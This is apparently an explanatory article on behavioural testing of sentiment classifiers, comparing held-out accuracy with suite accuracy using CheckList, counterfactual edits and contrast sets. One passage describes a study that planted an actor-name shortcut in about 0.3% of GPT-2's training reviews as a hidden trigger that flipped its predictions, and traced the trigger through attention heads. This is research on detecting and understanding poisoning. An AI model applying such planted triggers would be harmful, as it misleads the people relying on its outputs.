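# Behavioural testing of text classifiers with LLM-generated cases: what held-out accuracy misses

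## Background: held-out accuracy, behavioural tests and three kinds of text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. Developers usually measure its accuracy on held-out examples, which are labelled texts from the same collection as the training data, set aside before training. In behavioural testing, a tester writes short inputs with known correct answers, each aimed at a particular ability, and counts how many the classifier gets right. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text from a written instruction, can now produce these tests in bulk. The same classifier can score well on held-out examples and poorly on behavioural tests, or the reverse, which matters to anyone choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one.

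A convenient running example is classifying the sentiment of a product review as positive or negative from its text. A programmer could write rules by hand, for instance that a review is positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give this rule in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, and warn that such rules are fragile. In supervised learning, an algorithm instead learns to distinguish the categories from labelled examples. Labels for reviews are easy to get because customers leave star ratings. In *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) counted Amazon reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and dropped the three-star reviews. As a result, many lukewarm reviews never enter the training or test data.

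### Held-out accuracy and the assumption behind it

Developers divide their labelled reviews into three parts. The algorithm uses the training set to set the model's parameters. Developers use the validation set (which Jurafsky and Martin call the development test set) to make choices such as when to stop training or which of several models to keep. They should leave the test set untouched until the end. If they use it earlier to pick a version, the final score will be too high, because they will have picked the version that happened to suit those particular reviews.

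Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the test set:

$$\text{held-out accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $m$ is the number of test reviews, $y_i$ is the correct label of review $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted label. The bracket equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy can mislead when one category is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 mention a certain pie company. A program that always answers "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but finds none of those 100 tweets. The problem mostly goes away when there are similar numbers of positive and negative reviews.

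Held-out accuracy estimates the probability that the classifier will label a new review correctly, provided that the review comes from the same source as the test set. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the standard error of this estimate on 1,000 test reviews is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000}$, or about 0.95 percentage points. A larger test set from the same source reduces the standard error, but it does not measure how accurate the classifier is on reviews from other sources.

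The proviso is a strong one. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the training and test examples must come from the same generating process and the same sampling process. Developers usually ensure this by shuffling the collection and splitting it at random. This makes the two sets resemble each other, but it cannot make either set resemble next year's reviews or reviews on another website.

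Distribution shift is the name for a difference between the data on which developers trained a model and the data to which they apply it. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describe the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution $P_d$:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

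A shift is then a change in the weights $q_d$. In their product-review dataset, each domain is one reviewer. If a reviewer has weight zero in training and a positive weight in testing, the classifier is tested on a writer whose style was not in its training data. If every reviewer appears in both sets but the proportions change, the average score can still change, because some people's reviews are harder to classify than others'.

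A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training source but not in general. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, found an example in US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. The task was to tell sensitive cables from the rest by their content, but many paragraphs opened with a code such as "(S)" for secret. A classifier could predict the label from the code and ignore the content. A random split puts the same codes in the training and test sets, so using the shortcut raises held-out accuracy, and the problem shows up only when the classifier is tested on inputs without the codes.

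### Behavioural test suites

Software engineers have long tested large programs as black boxes. They supply an input and compare the output with what the program should produce, without looking at the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this practice to language processing with CheckList, a method and software tool, and took the term "behavioral testing" from Beizer's 1995 work on software. The paper exposed basic failures in commercial sentiment services and in research models with high held-out accuracy, and it won the award for best overall paper at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2020 conference.

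A behavioural test suite is a set of inputs with known expected outputs, written to check named abilities. The tester needs to see only the model's outputs, so the same suite can test a small model on a laptop or a company's paid service whose workings are secret. A functionality is one named ability or kind of input that a group of test cases checks, such as handling negation. Ribeiro and colleagues use the word "capability" and propose ten as a starting list, including vocabulary, negation, robustness to typos and fairness. They also named the three test types now in common use.

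A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a short, simple case with a known label that tests one functionality. The idea comes from unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for a single piece of code. "I didn't love the food" is an MFT for negation, and its label is negative. Ribeiro and colleagues generated such sentences from a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing. The software fills the slots with every combination of words from prepared lists, so five negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns would produce 1,000 sentences.

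An invariance test is a pair of inputs whose difference should not change the prediction. In one CheckList example, a customer tweets to an airline about missing something in San Jose, and the second version replaces San Jose with Denver. The city does not affect the sentiment, so a classifier that changes its prediction fails.

A directional expectation test is a pair of inputs whose difference should move the prediction in a stated direction. Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to the end of tweets addressed to airlines and required that the predicted sentiment not become more positive. Despite the test's name, the score did not have to change, and they counted a failure only if it rose by more than 0.1.

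Invariance and directional tests derive from what software engineers call metamorphic tests, which check the relation between two outputs rather than whether either is correct. Testers can therefore use real, unlabelled text, but a classifier can pass without being accurate. For example, a classifier that answers "positive" to every input passes every invariance test. Minimum functionality tests (MFTs) catch that classifier, but someone has to supply the correct labels.

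Suite accuracy is the share of cases in a behavioural test suite that a classifier gets right. (CheckList results usually appear as failure rates, the share it gets wrong.) If a suite has $N$ cases in all, $N_j$ of them for functionality $j$, and the classifier gets a share $a_j$ of those right, then

$$\text{suite accuracy} = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\, a_j$$

Whoever writes the suite chooses the weights $N_j/N$, whereas in held-out accuracy the weights come from how often each kind of input occurs in the source. A classifier that handles plain vocabulary perfectly and fails every negation scores 90% on a suite with 90 vocabulary cases and 10 negation cases, but 50% on a suite with 50 of each. The scores for separate functionalities are therefore usually more informative than the total.

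### Three families of classifier

The families differ mainly in how they turn a review into numbers and how they combine those numbers into a decision.

Linear classifiers and gradient-boosted trees commonly start from TF-IDF features, which represent a text by its word counts, with words common across the collection weighted down. The abbreviation stands for term frequency times inverse document frequency. For a word $t$ in a review $d$, the default version in scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, part of a widely used Python library, is

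$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d)\times\left[\ln\frac{1+n}{1+\text{df}(t)} + 1\right]$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the review, $n$ the number of reviews in the collection and $\text{df}(t)$ the number of reviews that contain the word. In a collection of four texts, a word that occurs in all four has a factor of 1 and a word that occurs in only one has a factor of 1.92. The software then rescales each review so that the squares of its values sum to 1, which keeps long reviews from having larger numbers merely because they are long. Developers often count pairs of adjacent words as well, so that "not good" becomes a feature of its own. Apart from such pairs, word order is gone.

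Logistic regression gives every feature a weight and adds up the results. With the features in a vector $x$, the weights in a vector $w$ and a constant $b$, the score and the probability of a positive review are

$$z = w\cdot x + b, \qquad P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and the classifier labels a review "positive" when its score is above 0. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels of the training reviews as probable as possible. Words like "awesome" end up with large positive weights and words like "abysmal" with large negative ones. A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes the same kind of weighted sum, but its training selects the weights whose boundary leaves the widest margin between the two classes of training examples.

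Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree is a series of yes-or-no conditions, for example whether the TF-IDF value of "refund" exceeds 0.1, and each path through the conditions ends in a number. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, one of the popular implementations, write the prediction for review $i$ as a sum over $K$ trees and train them one at a time. At step $t$ the algorithm looks for the tree $f_t$ that minimises

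$$\sum_{i} l\big(y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{(t-1)} + f_t(x_i)\big) + \Omega(f_t)$$

where $l$ measures the error, $\hat{y}_i^{(t-1)}$ is the sum of the trees so far, and $\Omega$ penalises trees with many branches or extreme values. LightGBM is another implementation. Unlike a weighted sum, a tree can treat a combination specially, such as "not" and "good" in the same review. With single-word features, though, it has no way to tell whether the "not" belonged to the "good".

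A fine-tuned transformer is a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained further on the labelled task. The best-known example is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). In pretraining, the developers hide about 15% of the words or word pieces in unlabelled text, and the network learns to fill them in from the context on both sides. To make a sentiment classifier, they add one output layer and continue training on reviews. This layer computes a weighted sum, much like the one in logistic regression, but its inputs are numbers that the network computes for a special marker at the start of the text, which depend on all the words and their order. The standard version has roughly 109 million parameters and accepts at most 512 word pieces, so developers cut longer reviews short.

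### Why cheap models are still in use

In 2026 a general-purpose LLM can label a review without training for the task, but developers still have good reasons to prefer something smaller, most obviously cost. In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, Ahmed (2026) compared linear classifiers with a fine-tuned nine-billion-parameter model at classifying short descriptions of symptoms into 24 diseases. Logistic regression and a linear SVM on TF-IDF features took under a millisecond per description on a laptop processor. They labelled 98.75% of the 240 test cases correctly, against 95.42% for the large model, a difference of eight cases. Ahmed chose the version of the large model that did best on those test cases, so the comparison if anything favoured it. But the descriptions are 12 to 55 words long and use distinctive vocabulary, which is close to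 ideal for classifiers based on word counts.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) also reports that, across six tasks, TF-IDF with logistic regression outperformed a compact fine-tuned neural model and cost orders of magnitude less. However, each linear classifier was trained on examples from its own task, while the neural model was trained on a general mixture.

Fine-tuned transformers fall between the other two kinds of classifier. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) tested BERT and its relatives on four standard datasets, two of them about sentiment, and found them 10 to 100 times cheaper and faster than prompting GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, with competitive and often better accuracy. Newer LLMs have since replaced both, and prices change, so the exact ratio will not last. Valdes Gonzalez also argues that a company running its own small model can freeze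 the version, reproduce an old decision and keep customers' text on its own machines, benefits that depend less on prices. However, in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs were better at spotting false statements, which takes more knowledge of the world than a training set can hold.

### Test cases written by a language model

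Behavioural testing takes a lot of human work, because someone has to write each template and fill its slots with sensible words. CheckList made the slots easier to fill by using a language model. For "I really ___ the flight", the model suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and a person sorted the suggestions by sentiment. People still had to write the templates. Li and colleagues object that templates take time to write, that their quality depends on the writer's expertise and imagination, and that sentences from the same template have much the same structure. The sentences may also look little like the texts the classifier will be used on.

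An LLM can write the whole sentence. The tester gives it a real review, an example of the desired output and an instruction to write short statements on the same subjects, each with one clear sentiment. It might turn a long complaint about a toy into "The pieces don't fit together", with the label negative. Repeating this for reviews of books, music and games yields hundreds of cases with varied wording, on topics that customers write about, for very little labour. The expected label comes from the LLM or from the original review's rating. If the label is wrong and nobody corrects it, the classifier's correct answer is counted as an error.

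## Theory: how a high held-out score can coexist with systematic failure

### Held-out accuracy as a weighted sum

Held-out accuracy is an average over every kind of input in the test set, so a classifier can fail on nearly all inputs of a rare kind and still score well. To calculate the effect, sort the inputs into groups by the functionality they need, with each input in exactly one group. Let $p_k$ be the share of inputs in group $k$ and $a_k$ the classifier's accuracy on that group. Held-out accuracy is then

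$$A = \sum_k p_k a_k$$

A classifier that gets every input in group $k$ wrong loses only $p_k$, the group's share of the test set, from its held-out accuracy. If that share is 2%, the loss is two percentage points.

Software engineers use the same sum to estimate how often a program will fail. They call the set of shares an operational profile, meaning the probability of each kind of request the program will receive in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) applies the idea to neural networks and treats ordinary test accuracy as one estimate of reliability in use. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied it to AI models that read hazard codes from chemical records. None of their three models failed on substances with a single code. On substances with several codes, GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 runs, while a small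 open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed in 30 of 70. The researchers assumed that 80% of requests would be of the harder kind, which gives Qwen a failure rate of about 34%. If only 20% were, the same model would fail about 9% of the time. (They used only nine substances, so the figures are rough.)

Suppose 2% of product reviews contain a negation reversal, which is a negation that reverses the sentiment, as in "I didn't love the food". Classifier A gets 96% of the other reviews right but only 20% of the reversals. Classifier B gets 94% of the other reviews right and 90% of the reversals.

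| | Calculation for A | A | Calculation for B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.20 | 94.5% | 0.98 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.90 | 93.9% |
| Suite accuracy, half the cases reversals | 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.20 | 58% | 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.90 | 92% |

A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would choose A, which gets four out of five reversals wrong. Replacing the $p_k$ with the suite's weights changes which classifier scores higher, even though each classifier's accuracy on each kind of review stays the same.

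Both scores are correct. If reversals make up a share $p$ of the reviews, A's accuracy exceeds B's by $0.02(1-p) - 0.70p$. This difference is zero when $p$ is about 2.8%, so A makes fewer mistakes than B only when reversals are rarer than that. Few developers would know whether reversals make up 2% or 3% of their reviews.

A suite can measure accuracy on rare cases more precisely than a held-out set can. A held-out set of 1,000 reviews would contain about 20 reversals, and an accuracy of 20% measured on 20 reviews has a standard error of 9 percentage points. With 200 reversals in a suite, the standard error is below 3 points. The tester can then estimate accuracy in use by multiplying each group's accuracy by its share of real reviews and adding the results, provided that the suite's reversals are about as difficult as real ones.

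Each group's share of the data also affects training. A learning algorithm usually minimises the average error over the training data, and fixing errors on a group that makes up 2% of the data reduces that average only slightly. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives this as a reason why classifiers often do badly on important subclasses. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of images. Many of these subsets were rare, but poor labels and subtle visual features also contributed.

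### Negation in real collections

Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, measured how common negation is and how well a classifier handles it. One of their corpora was SST-2, a standard set of sentences from movie reviews. They read all 263 of its validation examples that contained a negation and judged that removing it would not change the label in 63% of them. For example, "unrelenting wretchedness" is negative with or without the "un".

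They then tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94 on sentences without negation, 0.93 on sentences with it, and 0.86 on sentences where the negation mattered. Only about 11% of the 872 validation sentences contain a negation that matters, so the drop of 0.08 on them changes the overall score by less than 0.01. The mechanism in the example of A and B therefore operates in real data, but RoBERTa's weakness is far milder than A's.

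The share of negations also depends on the source. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) reports negation words in 26% of 89,552 customer-service tweets, compared with 13.5% in an earlier collection of tweets. If the share of reversals likewise doubled, from 2% to 4%, B would be the better choice, with 93.8% accuracy to A's 93.0%.

Counts of negation can mislead when a dataset includes phrases as well as whole sentences. Hossain and colleagues found negation in 16% of SST-2's entries and in 23–30% of sentences in general English, and concluded that SST-2 has too little of it. But most of SST-2's entries are training phrases cut out of longer sentences. In the validation set, which consists of whole sentences, the share is 30%.

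### Different inputs within the same functionality

The weights account for only part of the disagreement between the two scores. A suite's negation cases may also be harder or easier than the negations in real reviews. Let $q_k$ be the suite's weights and $b_k$ the accuracy on the suite's own cases. The difference between suite accuracy $S$ and held-out accuracy $A$ is then

$$S - A = \underbrace{\sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,a_k}_{\text{changed weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_k q_k\,(b_k - a_k)}_{\text{changed inputs}}$$

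Suppose the ordinary cases in the suite are one-line reviews with unusual vocabulary, and B gets 84% of them right instead of 94%. Its suite accuracy falls from 92% to 87%, which is 6.9 points below its held-out accuracy. The changed weights account for 1.9 points of that gap and the changed inputs for the other 5, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to negation.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a more general version that handles groups found in only one of the two data sources. If the training source contains no sarcasm, for instance, there is no held-out accuracy on sarcasm to compare with accuracy on the suite. They therefore compare performance directly only on inputs that are common in both sources, and account for the rest separately. To find these inputs, they train another classifier to predict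 which source an input came from, and give most weight to the inputs it cannot place with confidence.

Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict employment. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict, in which case reweighting the existing data could help. But if people with the same characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states, the developers need new labels or new features. Cai and colleagues tested the method on census records and satellite images, not on text.

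SST-2 and CheckList's sentiment suite, a common pairing in text classification, have both kinds of mismatch. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning*, trained BERT on SST-2 and tested it on the suite. SST-2's sentences are about movies, while many of the suite's cases are about airlines. The suite also includes neutral cases, which SST-2 lacks. Following CheckList, they counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. A classifier trained on two labels may rarely give such a probability (BERT's average confidence on the suite was 97%), so it can fail the neutral cases without having any particular difficulty with language.

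### Word counts, unseen words and short reviews

Changed inputs cause different problems for each family of classifier. With TF-IDF features, training fixes the vocabulary. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* guide explains that the software ignores any word that did not occur in the training collection. A text containing only such words becomes a row of zeros, and logistic regression gives it the constant score $b$, whatever the text means.

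More often, only some of the words are missing. One of the generated tests from Li and colleagues is a complaint about a mobile app, "Keeps kicking me off after initial enjoyment", followed by a sad-face emoji. The correct label is negative. The table shows how a logistic model would process it, using invented numbers. None of the 9,999 training reviews contains "kicking", and the constant $b$ is 0. The model also ignores the emoji, because scikit-learn's default settings keep only words of two or more letters.

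| Word | Training reviews with the word | TF-IDF before rescaling | After rescaling | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | 199 | 4.91 | 0.47 | +0.4 | +0.19 |
| kicking | 0 | none | none | none | 0 |
| me | 2,499 | 2.39 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| off | 999 | 3.30 | 0.31 | −0.8 | −0.25 |
| after | 1,999 | 2.61 | 0.25 | −0.6 | −0.15 |
| initial | 99 | 5.61 | 0.53 | −0.3 | −0.16 |
| enjoyment | 99 | 5.61 | 0.53 | +3.0 | +1.60 |

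For "keeps", the TF-IDF value is $\ln(10{,}000/200) + 1 = 4.91$. Dividing by 10.5, the square root of the sum of the squared values, gives 0.47, and multiplying by the weight gives +0.19. The contributions add up to 1.23, so the probability of "positive" is $1/(1+e^{-1.23})$, or 77%. The classifier gets the review wrong because of one strongly positive word. A reader can tell from the word order and from "kicking me off" that the enjoyment ended.

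Negation imposes a stricter limit on classifiers that add up weights for single words. Suppose that such a classifier must label "good" and "not bad" positive, and "bad" and "not good" negative. No single weight for "not" works, because it would have to be negative to turn "good" into a negative phrase and positive to turn "bad" into a positive one. Adding weights for pairs of adjacent words solves the problem for "not good" but not for "didn't turn out to be good".

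Short texts are also harder for a statistical reason. If a review has $m$ different words with equal TF-IDF values, rescaling makes each value $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.5 for four words and 0.1 for a hundred. Suppose the weights of the words in positive reviews average $\mu$ and vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The review's score then averages $\sqrt{m}\,\mu$, while its standard deviation stays at $\sigma$. With $\mu = 0.2$, $\sigma = 1$ and roughly normal scores, the classifier gets about 98% of hundred-word positive reviews right but only 66% of four-word ones. Generated tests tend to use blunter language than real reviews, which raises $\mu$ and helps the classifier, so this calculation cannot predict an actual suite score.

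The treatment of unseen words and the limit on single-word weights follow directly from how the software works. How much they reduce accuracy is a separate question. Li and colleagues found that both of their TF-IDF classifiers did worse on short generated tests than on real reviews, but they did not separate the effects of vocabulary, negation and length.

### Boosted trees and absent words

In a decision tree built on TF-IDF features, many conditions effectively test whether a word is present. XGBoost treats an absent word as a missing value, and during training it picks a default branch for missing values at each condition (Chen and Guestrin). A seven-word review lacks almost all the words the trees check for, so it follows the default branch at nearly every condition.

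This could cause errors because a word's absence is weaker evidence in a short text than in a long one. Suppose "refund" occurs in 10% of long negative reviews and 1% of long positive ones. Its absence from a long review multiplies the odds that the review is positive by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If 30 such words occur independently and all are absent, the odds rise by a factor of about 17. In a review one fourteenth as long, each word might occur in 0.7% of negative reviews and 0.07% of positive ones. The absence of all 30 would then raise the odds by a factor of only 1.2. Trees trained mainly on long reviews would treat the short review as though the larger factor applied. The absence of positive words has the opposite effect, so the net error could favour either class.

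This explanation is a conjecture. It fits LightGBM's weak results on Li and colleagues' generated tests, but they did not vary review length to check it. The Amazon collection also contains very short reviews, such as "Great album", so the trees probably did not learn only from long texts. One could test the idea by cutting held-out reviews to their first ten words and seeing whether LightGBM loses more accuracy than the other classifiers.

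### Pretrained encoders and shortcuts

A fine-tuned transformer has an advantage with unfamiliar words. BERT splits a word outside its vocabulary into smaller pieces instead of discarding it. Pretraining also gives similar internal representations to words that occur in similar contexts, such as "dull" and "lackluster", so a classifier fine-tuned on reviews that contain "dull" but not "lackluster" can still treat "lackluster" as negative.

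Li and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. They encoded their generated tests with a pretrained semantic-search model and plotted the results in two dimensions. The positive and negative tests were clearly separated, whereas the original reviews were mixed together. But this encoder was not one of the classifiers they compared, and the plot cannot show how much of BERT's performance comes from its handling of synonyms.

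Pretraining does not rule out shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues explain shortcuts in terms of the decision rules a classifier could learn. Many rules fit the training data, fewer also work on held-out data from the same source, and fewer still work on data from elsewhere. Shortcuts are rules that work on the training and held-out data but fail on data from elsewhere. As a demonstration, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, size or location, since all three give the right answer on held-out pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the locations, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

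They suggest several reasons why networks learn such rules. With the usual training objective, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple feature that predicts the label, and standard training algorithms also favour simple functions. More data from the same source rarely helps, because it contains the same correlation. In one task about choosing the right line of argument, BERT could do better than chance using only the presence of the word "not".

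The weighted sum also applies to a classifier that relies on a shortcut. The inputs split into two groups, those where the shortcut cue agrees with the label and those where it conflicts. If the training source has almost no conflicting inputs, their $p_k$ is close to zero, and failing on all of them barely changes held-out accuracy.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, demonstrated this by planting a shortcut. They trained GPT-2 to classify excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name in about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one actor for positive reviews and another for negative ones. The model classified 77% of the test reviews correctly with their original names. When the researchers swapped in the actor's name that conflicted with the review's label, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points. When 1% of the training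 reviews contained the names, the model misclassified every test review with a conflicting name.

Ordinary held-out testing would have missed the problem. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on reviews where the planted name agreed with the label, but if those reviews are 0.3% of the test set, overall held-out accuracy rises by only about 0.05 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. They recorded its internal activity on positive reviews with the "negative" actor's name, then copied parts of that activity into runs on the same reviews with a neutral name. Copying only the signals that passed from an early layer through a few late attention heads, which move information between words, reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy. This is direct evidence of how the shortcut works, although naturally occurring shortcuts in larger models could work differently. A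 linear classifier or a decision tree could learn the same shortcut by giving the name a large weight or its own branch, but a developer could find it more easily by reading the weights or branches.

Training on a behavioural test suite can also teach a model shortcuts. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained their BERT model further on CheckList's invariance and directional tests, but not on its minimum functionality tests. The model then labelled 95% of the movie reviews negative and over 99% of the minimum functionality tests positive. It had learned to give nearly the same answer throughout each collection, which is enough to pass invariance tests.

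### When a low suite score matters

A low suite score implies harm in use only if similar inputs occur there often enough, or if mistakes on them are costly enough. Let $r_k$ be the share of inputs in use that belong to group $k$, and $c_k$ the cost of a mistake on one of them. The expected cost per input is

$$\sum_k r_k\, c_k\, (1 - a_k)$$

If nobody sends the classifier inputs from group $k$, its accuracy on that group has no effect. When reversals make up 2% of reviews, classifier A makes 140 more mistakes than B on reversals per 10,000 reviews and 196 fewer on everything else. B is the better choice if a mistake on a reversal does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a mistake on another review. It may be hard to argue that it does for product reviews. In medicine, the difference in harm can be enormous. *No Subclass Left Behind* gives the example of a classifier with high overall accuracy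 that labels a rare but critical kind of abnormal lesion as benign.

A suite can also miss failures that matter. CheckList's sentiment suite tests whether changing a person's name alters the prediction, but Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that it has no such test for organisation names. A classifier could pass every case and still change its prediction when only a company name changes, and company names are common in product reviews.

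Developers can estimate the shares from a log of real inputs, but the estimates are very uncertain if the log is small. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate a range for each share. If $m$ of $M$ logged inputs belong to the group, the range runs from $m/(M+s)$ to $(m+s)/(M+s)$, where $s$ is the weight given to prior assumptions. With two reversals in 100 logged reviews and $s = 2$, the range is 2.0% to 3.9%. This includes the 2.8% at which A and B change places, even before allowing for ordinary sampling error, so a developer would need to label many more than 100 reviews to choose between A and B.

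## Evidence from tests written by people

The arithmetic shows that held-out accuracy and suite accuracy can differ widely, but only experiments can measure the actual gaps. Four studies from 2019 and 2020 did so using tests written by people. In two of the studies, people edited existing reviews and other texts, and in the other two they created new sentences, mostly from templates.

### Reviews edited to reverse the label

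In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to change movie reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment while keeping the text coherent. They drew 2,500 reviews from IMDb, a standard collection labelled positive or negative, after dropping the longest fifth. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, made the edits. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers inspected every edited review and rejected about 2%. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

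They trained five classifiers on original reviews only, then tested them on the 488 originals and on the edited versions. The SVM and naive Bayes are linear and used TF-IDF features. Naive Bayes estimates how common each word is in positive and negative reviews, and combines the evidence as if words occurred independently. The Bi-LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary. The ELMo-LSTM is also recurrent but starts from pretrained word representations. The fifth was BERT.

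| Classifier | 1,707 training reviews: original test | Edited test | 19,000 training reviews: original test | Edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% | 84.3% | 42.8% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| ELMo-LSTM | 81.9% | 66.7% | 86.5% | 64.3% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

BERT did best on both tests and lost only about 5 points on the edited reviews. With 19,000 training reviews, the SVM was 5 points behind BERT on the originals and 27 points behind on the edited versions. The SVM had slightly higher held-out accuracy than the Bi-LSTM but was 7 points worse on the edited reviews. More training data from the same source helped most classifiers a little on the edited reviews, but made naive Bayes and the ELMo-LSTM worse.

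The SVM was not guessing, although its 51% is about what guessing would give. A classifier that gave every edited review the same label as its original would get exactly one review in each pair right, so if it scored 80% on the originals, it would score 20% on the edited versions. The SVM scored higher because it responded to many of the edits, but in many other reviews the words the worker left alone outweighed the words the worker changed.

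Kaushik and colleagues found some of those words by inspecting the SVM's weights. "Romantic", "lives" and "works" counted strongly towards a positive label, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" towards a negative one. These words are shortcuts. Someone who rewrites a negative review of a horror film as positive has no reason to delete "horror", so the word still lowers the score.

Including edited reviews in the training data largely removed the problem. An SVM trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, got 87.3% of the edited test reviews right, compared with 54.3% for an SVM trained on 3,400 originals. Its accuracy on the original test was 1.4 points lower. Since the two SVMs used the same kind of features, the low scores in the table came largely from what the training data contained.

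However, the edited reviews also contain patterns. Workers who made a negative review positive tended to insert the same few words, such as "great", "best" and "amazing". BERT learned to tell edited reviews from originals with 77% accuracy, and an SVM trained only on edited reviews scored 91% on edited test reviews and 58% on originals. Some of the improvement from mixed training may therefore come from the workers' habits. But mixed training also raised the SVM's accuracy on Yelp reviews, which no worker had edited, from 81.8% to 87.6%.

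*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used edits by experts instead of crowd workers. A contrast set is a small group of texts that differ slightly from one test example and usually have a different label. The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, including IMDb, where they edited the same 488 test reviews. BERT's accuracy on these reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2% after the edits, about twice the drop Kaushik and colleagues measured with crowd workers' edits. The size of the drop thus depends partly on who writes the test. Mislabelled or confusing edits cannot explain most of it, because people who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

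Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the classifier gets every text right, including the original. For IMDb it was 77.8%, which adds almost no information to the two accuracies, since independent errors on the two versions would give 0.938 × 0.842, or 79.0%. On the other nine datasets, which cover tasks such as reading comprehension and grammatical analysis, the models' scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points.

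### CheckList

Edited reviews show that a classifier makes mistakes but do not sort them by functionality. CheckList sorts them with a grid whose rows are capabilities and whose columns are the three test types. The tester fills in as many cells as make sense and may put several tests in one cell. For example, Google's sentiment service failed 76.4% of the minimum functionality tests for negation. It failed none of the minimum functionality tests for named entities, but 20.8% of the invariance tests that changed a location.

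Ribeiro and colleagues tested the services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. The table gives some of the failure rates.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentiment words | "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Changed location | San Jose becomes Denver | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
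| Opinion changed over time | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Negated negative | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negation far from the positive word | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

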